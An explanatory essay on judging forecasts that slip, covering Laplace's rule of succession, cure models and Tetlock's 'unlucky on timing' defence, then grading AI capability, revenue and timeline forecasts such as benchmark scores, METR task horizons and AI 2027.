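The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a rule for a chance that is constant but unknown. If something has failed to happen in N trials, the rule gives it one chance in N + 2 of happening in the next. The trouble is deciding what counts as a trial. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*, imagine two seismologists whose region has had no earthquake for ten years. One treats the decade as a single trial and finds a 2 in 3 chance that the next decade will be quiet too. The other counts ten trials of a year each and gets 11 in 21. Cutting the time into ever smaller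 pieces brings the answer down to a half, and this limit gives Sevilla and Erdil's version of the rule. After T years without the event, the chance of none in the next t years is

1 ÷ (1 + t/T)

Suppose companies had been trying since 1960 to sell the device to half of homes. In 1970 T is ten, so there is an even chance of success by 1980, which is also Early's middle date. But the chance of still waiting in 2010 is 1 in 5, compared with about 1 in 740 under Early's bell curve. With the same 95% chance that the device ever succeeds, the log score for 2010 is −5.57, well above the sceptic's. If the device still hasn't succeeded by then, the probability that it ever will falls only to 79%, compared with 2.5% for Early.

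The assumption about speed also determines how a coherent forecaster should revise the date each time it slips. The table compares three forecasters who all predicted in 1970 that the event would happen in 1980. One has Early's bell curve, another assumes a constant yearly chance and knows its value, and the last uses the rule for an unknown rate.

| No arrival by | Further wait, bell curve | Further wait, known constant rate | Further wait, unknown rate |
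|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 10 years | 10 years | 10 years |
| 1980 | 7 years | 10 years | 20 years |
| 1990 | 4 years | 10 years | 30 years |
| 2000 | 3 years | 10 years | 40 years |
| Belief in 2010 that it will ever come | 2.5% | 54% | 79% |

The waits are middle estimates that assume the device eventually arrives. A forecaster who believes in a known constant rate can correctly keep saying that a technology is ten years away, provided they raise the chance of "never" each time. Under an unknown rate, the forecast date should move back two years for every year that passes. A receding date is therefore only weak evidence that a forecaster is evading the issue. It is harder to excuse when the forecaster's confidence that the device will ever arrive stays the same.

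Sevilla and Erdil warn that the rule effectively counts one success that nobody saw, so it is a poor guide when there are good reasons to expect a long wait and people have not been waiting long. Laplace's original rule does the same thing more crudely, since it gives an untried event a 50% chance on the first trial. According to *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession*, it therefore tends to exaggerate the chance of anything unprecedented.

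Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, replaced the 50% with a starting rate that the forecaster chooses from comparable cases. For ambitious technologies that a serious research field is trying to build, he favours a first-year rate between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. A starting rate of 1 in 100 gives roughly an even chance of success within 100 years. Davidson also assigned a 20% probability to "never" and calculated how 64 years of failure would change it. The 20% rises to 21% with a starting rate of 1 in 1,000, to 29% with 1 in 100, and to 67% with 1 in 10.

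The more optimistic a forecaster was about speed, the more a long failure should count against the whole idea. Davidson found the largest of these updates implausible and treated them as a strong reason to reject starting rates above 1 in 20. That is a sensible use of the arithmetic. Forecasters who can't believe that a few decades of delay would nearly refute the technology never believed in their narrow dates either, and should widen them. But widening the dates after they have passed, then scoring the result as the original forecast, gives the forecaster a second attempt. Davidson asks forecasters to set the starting weights on different rules as if they knew nothing of the failures, then update them on the failures.

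A forecaster can easily do this in advance by splitting the timing forecast between two theories of speed. Suppose Early had given equal weight in 1970 to the bell curve and the flat century. The score for 2010 would have been −5.31, far better than −7.77, and belief that the device would come would have stood at 85% when it did. The delay would have refuted the bell curve, cutting its share of the timing forecast from 50% to about 0.2%, but not the forecast that the device would come.

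### Never, or only late?

Forecasters can use this to revise a p they already have. Measuring p from experience is much harder, and medical statisticians have studied why.

*A Tutorial for Evaluating Cure Model Appropriateness* (Mudunkotuwa, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) explains that the share of cured patients can't be estimated unless the study runs longer than the slowest relapse. Until then, the data look the same whether a healthy patient is cured or just hasn't relapsed yet. Its example is a leukaemia trial that followed patients for about seven years. When the records were cut off after one year, patients were still relapsing, dying or failing treatment right up to the end, so the curve of patients without any of these events didn't show where it would level off. In the full records, no events occurred for more than a year before the end, and the curve had a long flat stretch. The tutorial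 also cites a reanalysis of six cancer trials at two dates each, in which the early estimates of average survival could differ meaningfully from the later ones, in no predictable direction.

One method for deciding whether a study has run long enough divides the share of uncured patients who haven't relapsed by the share of all patients who haven't. In the notation for forecasts, this ratio is (1 − G) ÷ (1 − pG), which is also the factor that multiplies p when a date passes without the event. Under this method, a study has run long enough once the ratio falls below 0.05. With Early's timing, this happens in 2008, two years before the device arrived, so by Early's own account enough time had already passed to judge whether it would. With the patient believer's timing, it happens a few months before the end of 2069. Forecasters can therefore put off this test for as long as they like by being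 vague enough about the date.

A single technology has no curve to inspect, but anyone can plot one for a large set of forecasts, and the set that Mullins checked is an obvious candidate. In that set, 57% of the events had happened by the time of the check. This is a minimum for p, the share that will ever happen, because some of the missing events may only be late. A researcher could recheck the list every five years to see whether new arrivals were becoming rare. If hardly any came between 2018 and 2028, most of the events still missing would probably never happen.

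The dispute over the Picturephone shows the same difficulty. Noll in effect argued that p was small, while anyone who blamed the price and the shortage of other users in effect argued that G was late, and the sales figures fitted both views. Evidence that bears on only p or only G would have helped more. For example, the falling cost of sending pictures was almost entirely evidence about timing, and the dislike of being seen that Noll found among his audiences was evidence about whether people would ever adopt the Picturephone.

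### What direction alone is worth

A scorer can award Early's 1.6 points for direction separately from the timing penalty only by setting a date after which an event that still hasn't happened counts as "never."

Nobody can refute a forecast that something will happen eventually. Even if no one has holidayed on the Moon by 3000, the claim that people will one day do so could still come true. A scorer who credits each forecast that comes true and leaves the rest open would give the best record to whoever predicted everything. Credit for direction therefore needs a closing date too, such as 2070 for the device.

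Even then, the credit depends on what other people thought. Early's 95% was worth 1.6 points against a sceptic who gave the device a 20% chance. If most informed people in 1970 already gave it 90%, the same forecast was worth only 0.05 points. If they gave it 2%, the forecast was worth 3.9 points, more than the 3.1 that Early lost through false precision. With these numbers, being right about direction makes up for being 30 years out only if most informed people gave the device less than about a 4% chance.

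Few of the famous early forecasts pass such a test. Baran was not the only forecaster to list future home services in 1970, and within a few years Veith was sure such services would come. Baran therefore deserves much credit for detail but little for the general direction. NASA's forecast of collecting more data than in 1974 deserves no credit.

Scoring a forecaster against the crowd can be unfair to a good one, who may have persuaded the crowd. By the time Baran's ideas were familiar, some of the people who agreed with him had probably read him. The comparison should therefore use opinion from just before the forecast appeared, but for most old forecasts nobody recorded it. Surveys such as Japan's help because they ask many experts the same question on the same day, so a later reader can see whose answers differed from the rest.

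Specific claims also score higher. In 1970 it was easy to predict that people would some day make video calls, but a prediction that the calls would be free and made on devices bought for other reasons would have scored much higher, because hardly anyone expected that.

### "Just unlucky on timing"

The psychologist Philip Tetlock has shown how experts use the off-on-timing defence. In the second study of *Close-Call Counterfactuals and Belief-System Defenses* (1998), he used forecasts that specialists had made about countries they knew well. Each forecast covered a fixed period and had a stated confidence. One was about whether the Soviet Communist Party would grow more authoritarian in the five years after 1988. When the period was over, Tetlock asked the specialists, both those who had been right and those who had been wrong, how far they agreed with various statements about the outcome,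 including that they had just been unlucky on timing.

On a nine-point scale, experts whose forecasts had failed gave this statement an average of 6.1, and those whose forecasts had come true gave it 4.5. The experts who had been right had nothing to excuse, so their average roughly measures how reasonable the statement sounds to someone with no stake in it. The gap was much wider on whether Canada would hold together, at 8.0 against 4.4, and there was no gap on South Africa.

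A simple explanation for the contrast between the two countries, though only a guess, is that experts who had expected Quebec to leave Canada could say that it still might, while those who had expected white minority rule to last in South Africa had already seen it end. The second group couldn't say they were wrong only about timing. They argued instead that without two exceptional leaders, F.W. de Klerk and Nelson Mandela, things could easily have gone the other way. The off-on-timing defence works only for an event that hasn't happened yet, so it can't excuse a forecast that something would continue once it has ended.

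Afterwards, the experts who had been wrong were nearly as confident in their view of the situation as those who had been right. Tetlock found that people who relied heavily on such defences barely lowered their confidence, while those who had been wrong and didn't use them lowered it. The experts who had been most confident beforehand defended themselves most, as did those who scored high on a questionnaire about disliking ambiguity.

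This runs against the update formula. Write q for the probability an expert gave to the event by the deadline, so that q = pG. The formula becomes

p′ = (p − q) ÷ (1 − q)

For any given initial belief that the event will eventually happen, a higher q leaves a lower p′. The people who had been most confident that it would happen by the deadline should therefore have changed their minds the most, but they were the most likely to argue that they didn't need to.

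Tetlock was careful not to call the defences a bias, since any of them might be true. His data can't show which were, because the experts gave their confidence for the fixed period but not for "ever", which is the p in the formula. An expert on Canada who privately thought secession 80% likely within the period and 95% likely eventually could reasonably say, after the miss, that it was still 75% likely. One who thought it 80% likely within the period and 81% likely eventually should have dropped to 5%. Both would have given Tetlock the same answer. Decades later Quebec was still part of Canada, which is evidence against the 95% estimate but doesn't disprove it.

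### When the defence is legitimate

The easiest case is a forecaster who gave two probabilities at the start, one that the event would happen by the deadline and one that it would ever happen. After a miss, the formula gives the probability that it will still happen, so nobody has to argue about whether the forecaster is sincere. Writing "80% by 1980, 95% by 2070" takes one extra sentence, but very few of the old forecasts contain anything like it. Bagdikian's forecast for two-way television services, 30% by 1980 and 51% by 1990, comes close. After the miss in 1980, he could have said that the chance of success in the next decade was still 30% (0.21 ÷ 0.70) without changing his mind.

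Without the second number, the forecaster can still argue from evidence other than the calendar. The update formula uses only the fact that the event hasn't happened. If ownership of the device had climbed from 2% of homes in 1980 to 30% in 2000, Early would have had excellent reason to expect it to reach half, whatever the bell curve implied. Similar evidence counted against the Picturephone, since customers in Pittsburgh were giving up their sets. In 2001, after Webvan's collapse, a backer of home grocery delivery could point to little besides the general growth of online shopping, which was a modest reason to wait longer but not to keep the old date.

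A forecast credited as right but late also has to be the forecast that was originally made. The video calls people now make on other companies' services don't make AT&T's subscriber forecasts correct.

A forecaster who claims to have been wrong only about timing should also accept a penalty for the miss by giving a lower probability than before and a new date, both of which others can score. AT&T did part of this when it moved its forecast of general residential use of the Picturephone to the 1990s. That date was still about 20 years too early, if general use means that half of adults have made a video call.

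## AI forecasts that have come due

In 1957 the American economist Herbert Simon forecast that a computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years. It took forty, which gives a signed timing error of +30 years and a pace ratio of 0.25. Misses like Simon's gave AI forecasters a reputation for promising too much too soon, but most forecasts about AI's abilities that have come due since 2022 underestimated how fast AI would progress.

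One set of forecasts comes from a 2022 tournament held by the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict. Participants included specialists and "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting world events. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the questions have now resolved. AI models scored much higher on three standard tests than participants had expected, and the superforecasters underestimated them most.

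### Benchmark scores

In October 2026 Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, compared forecasts by superforecasters, AI researchers, company leaders and himself with the previous 18 months of AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), he concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were mostly the only ones who overestimated it.

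Todd joined a forecasting panel in August 2025. One question was about FrontierMath, a set of hundreds of original mathematics problems that typically take experts hours or days. He expected AI to score 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. The best score reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. If 94% is close enough to his figure for 2030, his forecast was three to four years too late, with a pace ratio between 4 and 5, depending on whether he meant the beginning or the end of that year. He was still more optimistic than most of the panel.

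Most forecasters also expected models to reach a three-hour task horizon at an 80% success rate by the end of 2026. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, defines the task horizon as the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes at a set success rate. Models reached three hours in April, an error of −8 months. If those forecasts also date from August 2025, the pace ratio is 16 forecast months ÷ 8 actual months, or 2. Todd had forecast six hours, which looked about right in October.

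Todd gives two reasons for his misses. He didn't appreciate that going from 2% to 4% on a benchmark is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%, a common difficulty with compounding. He was also unsure whether a faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so he often picked a number halfway between the fast trend and the slow one. The midpoint is a natural point forecast, but it matched neither trend, and splitting the probability between the two would have been safer.

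Forecasters did better when they looked only one year ahead. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scores survey forecasts of benchmark results at the end of 2025. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) gives the survey's figures for SWE-bench Verified.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Median forecast | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
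| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real software bugs | 88% | 81% |
| OSWorld | Simple tasks on a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench | Hacking challenges | 62% | 82% |

One forecast was too high, one was nearly exact and two were too low, so they leaned only mildly towards underestimation. Late answers also improved the FrontierMath forecast. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* explains that OpenAI's o3 model scored 24% at the end of 2024, already above the median forecast for the end of 2025. People who answered after that result gave much higher numbers.

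### A proof 28 years ahead of the median

The largest miss in Todd's comparison concerns mathematics. The research group AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, asking almost the same questions each time, according to its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) and a later FAQ on its methods. More than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading conferences took part in the December 2024 edition. Todd reports that their median estimate for when AI would solve an unsolved problem like the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose those seven problems in 2000 and offered $1 million for each.

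OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium problems, on 5 September 2026. They proved that a fluid that starts at rest, under a smooth outside force, can develop a point of infinite speed in a finite time. According to ifeng's *10,000 AI copies crack a Millennium problem in 88 hours* (2026), a Chinese news report, around 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours and exchanged 2.7 million messages, and another model then took 17 hours to put the whole proof through the proof checker Lean.

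The signed timing error is 2026 − 2054, or −28 years. The researchers expected to wait about 30 years, but it took 21 months, so the pace ratio is 30 ÷ 1.75, or about 17. The videophone, by contrast, took longer than AT&T chairman Romnes predicted, by a factor of five at most.

The survey's wording makes the miss slightly worse. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 edition, in which 2,778 researchers estimated when tasks would become *feasible* for AI, and a task may be feasible for some time before anybody pays to have it done. OpenAI tried the Millennium problems only after hearing a rumour on 1 September that somebody else had solved two of them, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, put the cost at around $10 million.

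Survey answers also depend on how the question is framed. Grace and colleagues found in 2023 that the median forecast was 2047 for machines outperforming humans at every task, but 2116 for full automation of every occupation. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists this sensitivity as a weakness of such surveys, and notes that they may attract researchers who are optimistic about the field. Optimism does not seem to explain the error on the mathematics question, however.

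The panel that Todd joined asked a looser question. The *Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports the views of 339 experts on whether AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium problem. The median expert gave this a 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. All three deadline questions now have the answer yes, so the Brier scores are

(1 − 0.1)² = 0.81, (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64 and (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16

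The average Brier score is 0.54, which is worse than the 0.25 that answering 50% each time would have scored. Todd gave 7% for the end of 2027, which scores 0.86. The experts disagreed widely, and a quarter of them thought the chance by 2030 was at least 50%.

The question remains open under a stricter wording. The forecasting site Metaculus requires an AI "operating independently" and a proof in a peer-reviewed journal (*When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?*, 2024). In June 2026 the median of 17 forecasters there was December 2035. Several mathematicians coordinated OpenAI's agents without contributing as subject experts, according to Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026). Most judges would probably call that independent, but journal publication takes time. A Metaculus forecaster who expected the proof in 2026 and the journal in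 2028 could have given a later date than the panel without disagreeing about AI.

Todd names Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, as one of the few people who predicted it, in July 2025. The AI critic Gary Marcus called that forecast "pure fantasy".

### Cotra's forecast for 2026

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher now at METR, published a probability distribution for AI's task horizon at the end of the year, then withdrew it seven weeks later. The best model at the time had a task horizon of about five hours at a 50% success rate. The long-run trend of a little under two doublings a year implied slightly less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. Because recent growth looked faster, she set her median higher, at 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 and a 20% chance of more than about 40.

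In February, METR measured Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at around 12 hours. Assuming steady growth from five hours to 24, Cotra would have expected a 12-hour horizon in late July. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), she wrote that AI agents would probably have a horizon of more than 100 hours by the end of the year.

She has good reason to distrust the single measurement. METR's 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because its test had only 19 tasks that would take a person more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of those at least some of the time. The quantity she forecast in January could be measured at the time, but the same shortage of long tasks makes her new forecast nearly impossible to score. She doubted that METR could build a test that would still measure the best models in December, so a forecast of 100 hours may turn out to be right without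 anyone being able to show it.

The "again" in Cotra's title refers partly to her 2020 forecast of when computing power would suffice for AI that could transform the economy. According to a retrospective by the blogger Scott Alexander, quoted in a comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, her assumptions about spending and the price of computing held up well. But she had assumed that better algorithms would add 30% a year to what a given amount of computing could do, and the true figure was about 200%. She had said that she was least sure of this number. Over five years, growth of 30% a year multiplies to 3.7 and growth of 200% a year multiplies to 243, so this error outweighed the assumptions she got right.

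### Promises of six months

Company leaders' forecasts were too early, as forecasts from people with products to sell usually are. Todd's rule of thumb is that whatever they said would happen in six months happened in six to 18 months. He calls this only a little too optimistic, which is right if the error is measured in years, since it is never more than +1 year. But the pace ratio ranges from 1 down to 0.33 (6 ÷ 18), and the low end is not much better than Simon's.

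Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. He didn't specify whose code. AI was not writing 90% of all code by the end of 2025, nearly ten months later, so if he meant all code, the error is more than +3 months and the pace ratio is below about 0.6. In October 2025 Amodei said the forecast was already true inside Anthropic and at some companies it worked with. By that standard he was about a month late, with a ratio of 6 ÷ 7, or 0.86. Most people understood him to mean all code, and they were right to count the forecast as a miss.

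The share of code that AI writes is also a poor guide to how much AI helps. Suppose an engineer spends 30% of the week writing code, and AI does 90% of that work without taking any of the engineer's time. The engineer saves 27% of the week and works about 1.4 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.73). *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reports two estimates of how much AI speeds up coding. A METR study found a factor of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thinks is too low because enthusiasts were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff estimated a factor of about 4 in April 2026, which is probably too high.

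*Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), AI Forecast Ledger's site for tracking prominent predictions, had settled five of them by September 2026. It counted one hit, an AI gold medal at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and four misses. The misses were Amodei's forecast, Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025, and computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021.

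One hit in five doesn't necessarily contradict Todd, because the two counts measure different things. A deadline forecast can only be right or too early, the reverse of Brooks's "no earlier than" predictions. Forecasts of a level, such as a benchmark score on a given date, can miss in either direction. A list of bold deadlines will therefore always make forecasters look somewhat too optimistic. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, makes about ten predictions each time, mostly with deadlines. It has graded 69 of them since 2018 and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. That is a better record than the Ledger's, and the predictions weren't selected for boldness.

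### The pace of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a month-by-month story of AI progress that ends with AI automating AI research and becoming superhuman in 2027. Its many dated numbers make it unusually easy to check, and two of its authors have graded it.

Lifland and Kokotajlo's method amounts to estimating a pace ratio for each number in the scenario. In February 2026 they reported that progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and by August they put it at 70 to 90%. At the August pace, an event the scenario placed a year after publication would happen about 13 to 17 months after publication.

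The average depends on choices the authors made after seeing the results. Seven of the 15 individual predictions in the first round were about computing power, so they averaged by category instead of by prediction. This lowered the score, which would have been 75% as a plain average or 84% as a median. In August they dropped some old predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025. They had expected the best SWE-bench Verified score to rise from 72% to 85%, but it reached only 74.5%, about a fifth of the way. They also dropped predictions about computing power, which had mostly gone well, so the net effect on the score is unclear.

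The task horizon forecast has two possible scores. AI models were progressing at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the April 2025 forecasting model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the published curve, which contained an error. Readers saw the published curve and could have acted on it, so 0.66 is the fairer score for the forecast, while 1.04 is better evidence about the forecasting model.

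The forecasters expected OpenAI's valuation to reach $500 billion in June 2025, but it did so in October. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges that their biggest error was in how prominent AI would be in the public's mind, though they wondered whether they had chosen a poor survey to measure it. They also expected China to merge its AI projects into a national effort by mid-2026, but it had not.

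In a note added in November 2025, the scenario's authors explained that 2027 had been their single most likely year and that their median dates were somewhat later. The most likely year comes before the median when a date distribution has a long tail of late years. The scenario was therefore more likely than not to run ahead of events, so a pace below 1 does not mean that the authors' actual forecasts were too early. A pace of 70 to 90% is close for a story they expected to be a little fast.

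The measure that had lowered their score, how much AI speeds up AI research, then jumped. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) that METR's estimates for Anthropic implied AI was speeding up progress there by a factor of 1.7, five months ahead of the scenario. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November, which is a log score below ln 0.04, or −3.2, at a three-month horizon. They had moved their forecasts later during 2025 and have moved them earlier since, so their corrections have also missed in both directions.

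### Short tasks in real use

Ramez Naam, a technology writer, argues that the benchmarks behind these forecasts measure the wrong thing. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), he compares the task lengths implied by METR's measure with those that models manage in data OpenAI and Google have published on their staff's use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the implied length is 33 times what OpenAI observed and 41 times what Google observed. By the same test, the figures in *AI 2027* are more than 100 times too long. For the best models on 1 September 2026, the benchmarks implied a task length of 26.7 hours, which Naam puts at 133 times OpenAI's estimate and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply tasks of about 12 minutes of human work at OpenAI and nine at Google.

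The 33-fold gap is about five doublings. At the four months per doubling that Kokotajlo estimated in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, real use would trail the benchmark by about 20 months. Naam finds that OpenAI's real-use figure grew far more slowly than the benchmark between June and October, so the lag is getting longer.

In an addendum, Naam answers three objections from critics. The first is that he estimated METR's measure indirectly, from Epoch AI's index of many benchmarks. The second is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the companies he has data for. He accepts that he lacks Anthropic's data and blames the company for not publishing them. The third is that some of the tasks people give an AI at work are impossible.

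Impossible tasks matter more than they might seem to. Suppose a model's success rate on feasible tasks of length L hours is

1 ÷ (1 + (L ÷ 10)^0.86)

Suppose a model has a task horizon of ten hours at 50% success and two hours at 80%. If 15% of the tasks at every length are then made impossible, the model must succeed on 94% of the feasible ones to succeed on 80% overall, so its 80% horizon falls to 24 minutes. If 19% are impossible, the 80% horizon falls below four minutes, about 1/32 of the original two hours. At 20%, the model doesn't reach 80% success at any length.

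If 19% of tasks were impossible, that could produce the whole gap without the model being any less capable, but it would cut the 50% horizon only from ten hours to just under six. Most of the gap should therefore disappear at 50% success if impossible tasks are the explanation, but not if Naam is right that real work is much harder for AI than benchmarks are. People hand over more ambitious work as models improve, so a rising share of impossible tasks could also explain why the gap is growing.

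Another possibility is that both sides are right about different kinds of work. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports that models can often complete very large software projects when the result is easy to check. Benchmarks consist almost entirely of tasks with checkable answers, a point Naam also makes. METR is working on messier tests.

His objection doesn't change the score of anyone who forecast METR's measure, because AI reached the three-hour mark eight months early regardless of what people do at OpenAI. But it weakens the case of anyone who read the benchmark as a forecast of what AI would do at work, as many readers of *AI 2027* did.

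### Revenue, growth and jobs

Revenue is closer to an effect in Amara's sense than a benchmark score, which is not one. Revenue forecasts have mostly been too low. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be earning a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but Todd reports that they passed $100 billion in July. Kokotajlo and colleagues, who are usually optimistic, expected the largest AI company to be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

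There are exceptions. Todd's own median forecast for all the leading companies at the end of 2026 was $225 billion, which he thinks may be too high. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard*, written in June 2026, puts AI revenue well behind the rate of about $100 billion a year that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had sketched in 2024. The size of the gap depends on whether that figure was for one company or for several combined.

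AI use at work has also run slightly ahead of forecasts. Most forecasters on Todd's panel expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. But neither this use nor the revenue has yet had large effects on GDP or employment. Most forecasters had expected that, and Todd wrote in March 2025 that most of the economy would probably carry on "pretty much as normal for a while". However, a forecast of no large change is easy to get right over 18 months.

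The people who did forecast an effect on jobs were too early, as the short-run half of Amara's law predicts. Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because within five years AI would read scans better than they could. Ten years later radiologists are still at work, so the pace ratio for his forecast about the job is below 5 ÷ 10, or 0.5. His forecast about reading scans might score much better. Hospitals can buy AI long before they reorganise their work around it, as factories did with electric motors.

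## Judging AI timeline forecasts still open

The most disputed forecasts, of when AI will surpass humans at nearly all intellectual work, are still open and decades apart. Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project wrote in November 2026 that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gave 2050 for AI that beats strong professionals at all mainly non-physical work, and the median superforecaster gave 2047. The two sources forecast different events, which could explain some of the gap.

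### Which event each date refers to

Lifland and colleagues forecast the arrival of two kinds of AI. A "Superhuman AI Researcher" exists once a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. "Top-Expert-Dominating AI" is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees that the dates should move earlier but thinks a Superhuman AI Researcher is less than 50% likely in 2027.

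The institute's panel, which answered in April and May 2026, used a longer definition. The AI must be on sale and cost no more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labour. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. The event counts only if more than half of the panel agrees that such an AI exists.

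| Forecaster | Event | Forecast | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI Researcher | Probably in 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | 35–65% before 2028 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Mowshowitz | Superhuman AI Researcher | Under 50% in 2027 | None stated |
| Panel's median expert | Majority agrees that AI beats 90th-percentile professionals | 2050 | It happens before 2100 |
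| Panel's median superforecaster | Same as for the experts | 2047 | It happens before 2100 |

A median of 2050 sounds like a 50% chance by 2050, but the median expert gave only an 80% chance that the event would happen before 2100 at all. If it does, the expert put a 25% chance on 2039 or earlier and a 75% chance on 2065 or earlier. Multiplying gives the overall chances:

by 2039: 0.8 × 0.25 = 20%

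by 2050: 0.8 × 0.50 = 40%

by 2065: 0.8 × 0.75 = 60%

The overall chance therefore does not reach 50% until about 2057. The date is approximate because the median answers to separate questions may come from different people.

Most of the gap comes from disagreement about how fast AI will improve, and differing definitions explain little of it. Lifland and colleagues gave at least a 35% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks by the end of 2027. The panel gave only about a 20% chance by 2039 to an easier feat, beating a 90th-percentile professional. The panel also required a product on sale, a limit on cost and a majority vote. These conditions could add years, especially if a company kept its best model to itself, but they would have to add about two decades to explain the gap between 2028 and 2050.

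Part of the difference comes from when the forecasts were made. The panel answered before METR estimated in November that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past. That estimate influenced Lifland and colleagues more than anything else. In August, their co-author Daniel Kokotajlo had given only a 23% chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI by the end of 2027, according to a reader's comment on the AI Futures Project's blog.

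Question wording can also move survey answers by more than logic allows, as it did in the survey by Grace and colleagues. An earlier question to the institute's panel is another example. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* points out that the question asked what percentage of panel members would describe progress as "rapid" in 2030, which is not the probability of rapid progress. Suppose a member thinks rapid progress is only 5% likely, and expects 80% of the panel to call progress rapid if it is and 20% to call it rapid if it is slower. That member should answer 0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.2, or 23%. The institute corrected its description of the question but maintained that its main findings stood.

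### What can be scored before the event

A forecaster loses points for probability placed on dates that have already passed, but usually not many. One of the three methods behind Kokotajlo's August forecast, with about half the weight, gave a 10% chance of an "Automated Coder" by November 2026. Kokotajlo and colleagues define this as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. If that hasn't happened by then, the 10% forecast gets a log score of ln 0.9, or −0.11, against −0.01 for a sceptic who had said 1%. If it then happens in 2027, someone who gave that year 40% will beat someone who gave it 4% by 2.3 points, far more than the sceptic's earlier lead of about 0.1.

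But nobody can observe what a company "would rather" do. The Automated Coder could arrive without any company laying off an engineer, and the Superhuman AI Researcher has the same problem. Scorers need to agree on a visible sign in advance, or they will argue about whether these milestones have arrived, as Brooks did over driverless taxis.

Forecasts from the same source can also contradict each other. The same reader noticed that Kokotajlo's median for Top-Expert-Dominating AI was November 2028, a month before his median for the AI researcher, even though the AI researcher should come first. A month is trivial, but the panel's answers on task horizons are more inconsistent. The best horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, which means doubling about every seven months. At that pace the horizon would reach eight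 hours in September 2027. The median expert instead gave an even chance of eight hours by 2030, so the experts either expected growth to slow sharply or didn't check their answers against each other. For the same milestone, superforecasters gave 2028 and the public gave 2037.

Before the survey closed, METR published a horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. The panel's forecast for the end of the year had almost come true by 8 May. This counts against the experts' judgement of short-term progress, but against their 2050 date only if they think that AI's ability to do longer tasks leads to human-level AI. An interim milestone is useful for scoring when the forecaster has explained beforehand how reaching it would change the forecast.

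METR (2025) proposed a milestone of this kind, suggesting that a threefold increase in the pace of AI progress might mean AI was having transformative effects on research. It estimates an increase of about twofold at Anthropic and would not be surprised by anything from 1.3-fold to threefold. The milestone has probably not been reached, but the range includes it and the estimate covers only one company.

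Faster progress doesn't necessarily mean that AI is speeding itself up. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* fitted several curves to four measures of capability and found that three had sped up, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Two separate straight lines fitted these three best. One new technique would produce a single change of slope, whereas a feedback loop would keep making the line steeper. The two can look alike for a year or more, so a forecaster who expects a loop should say how steep the line must be by a given date.

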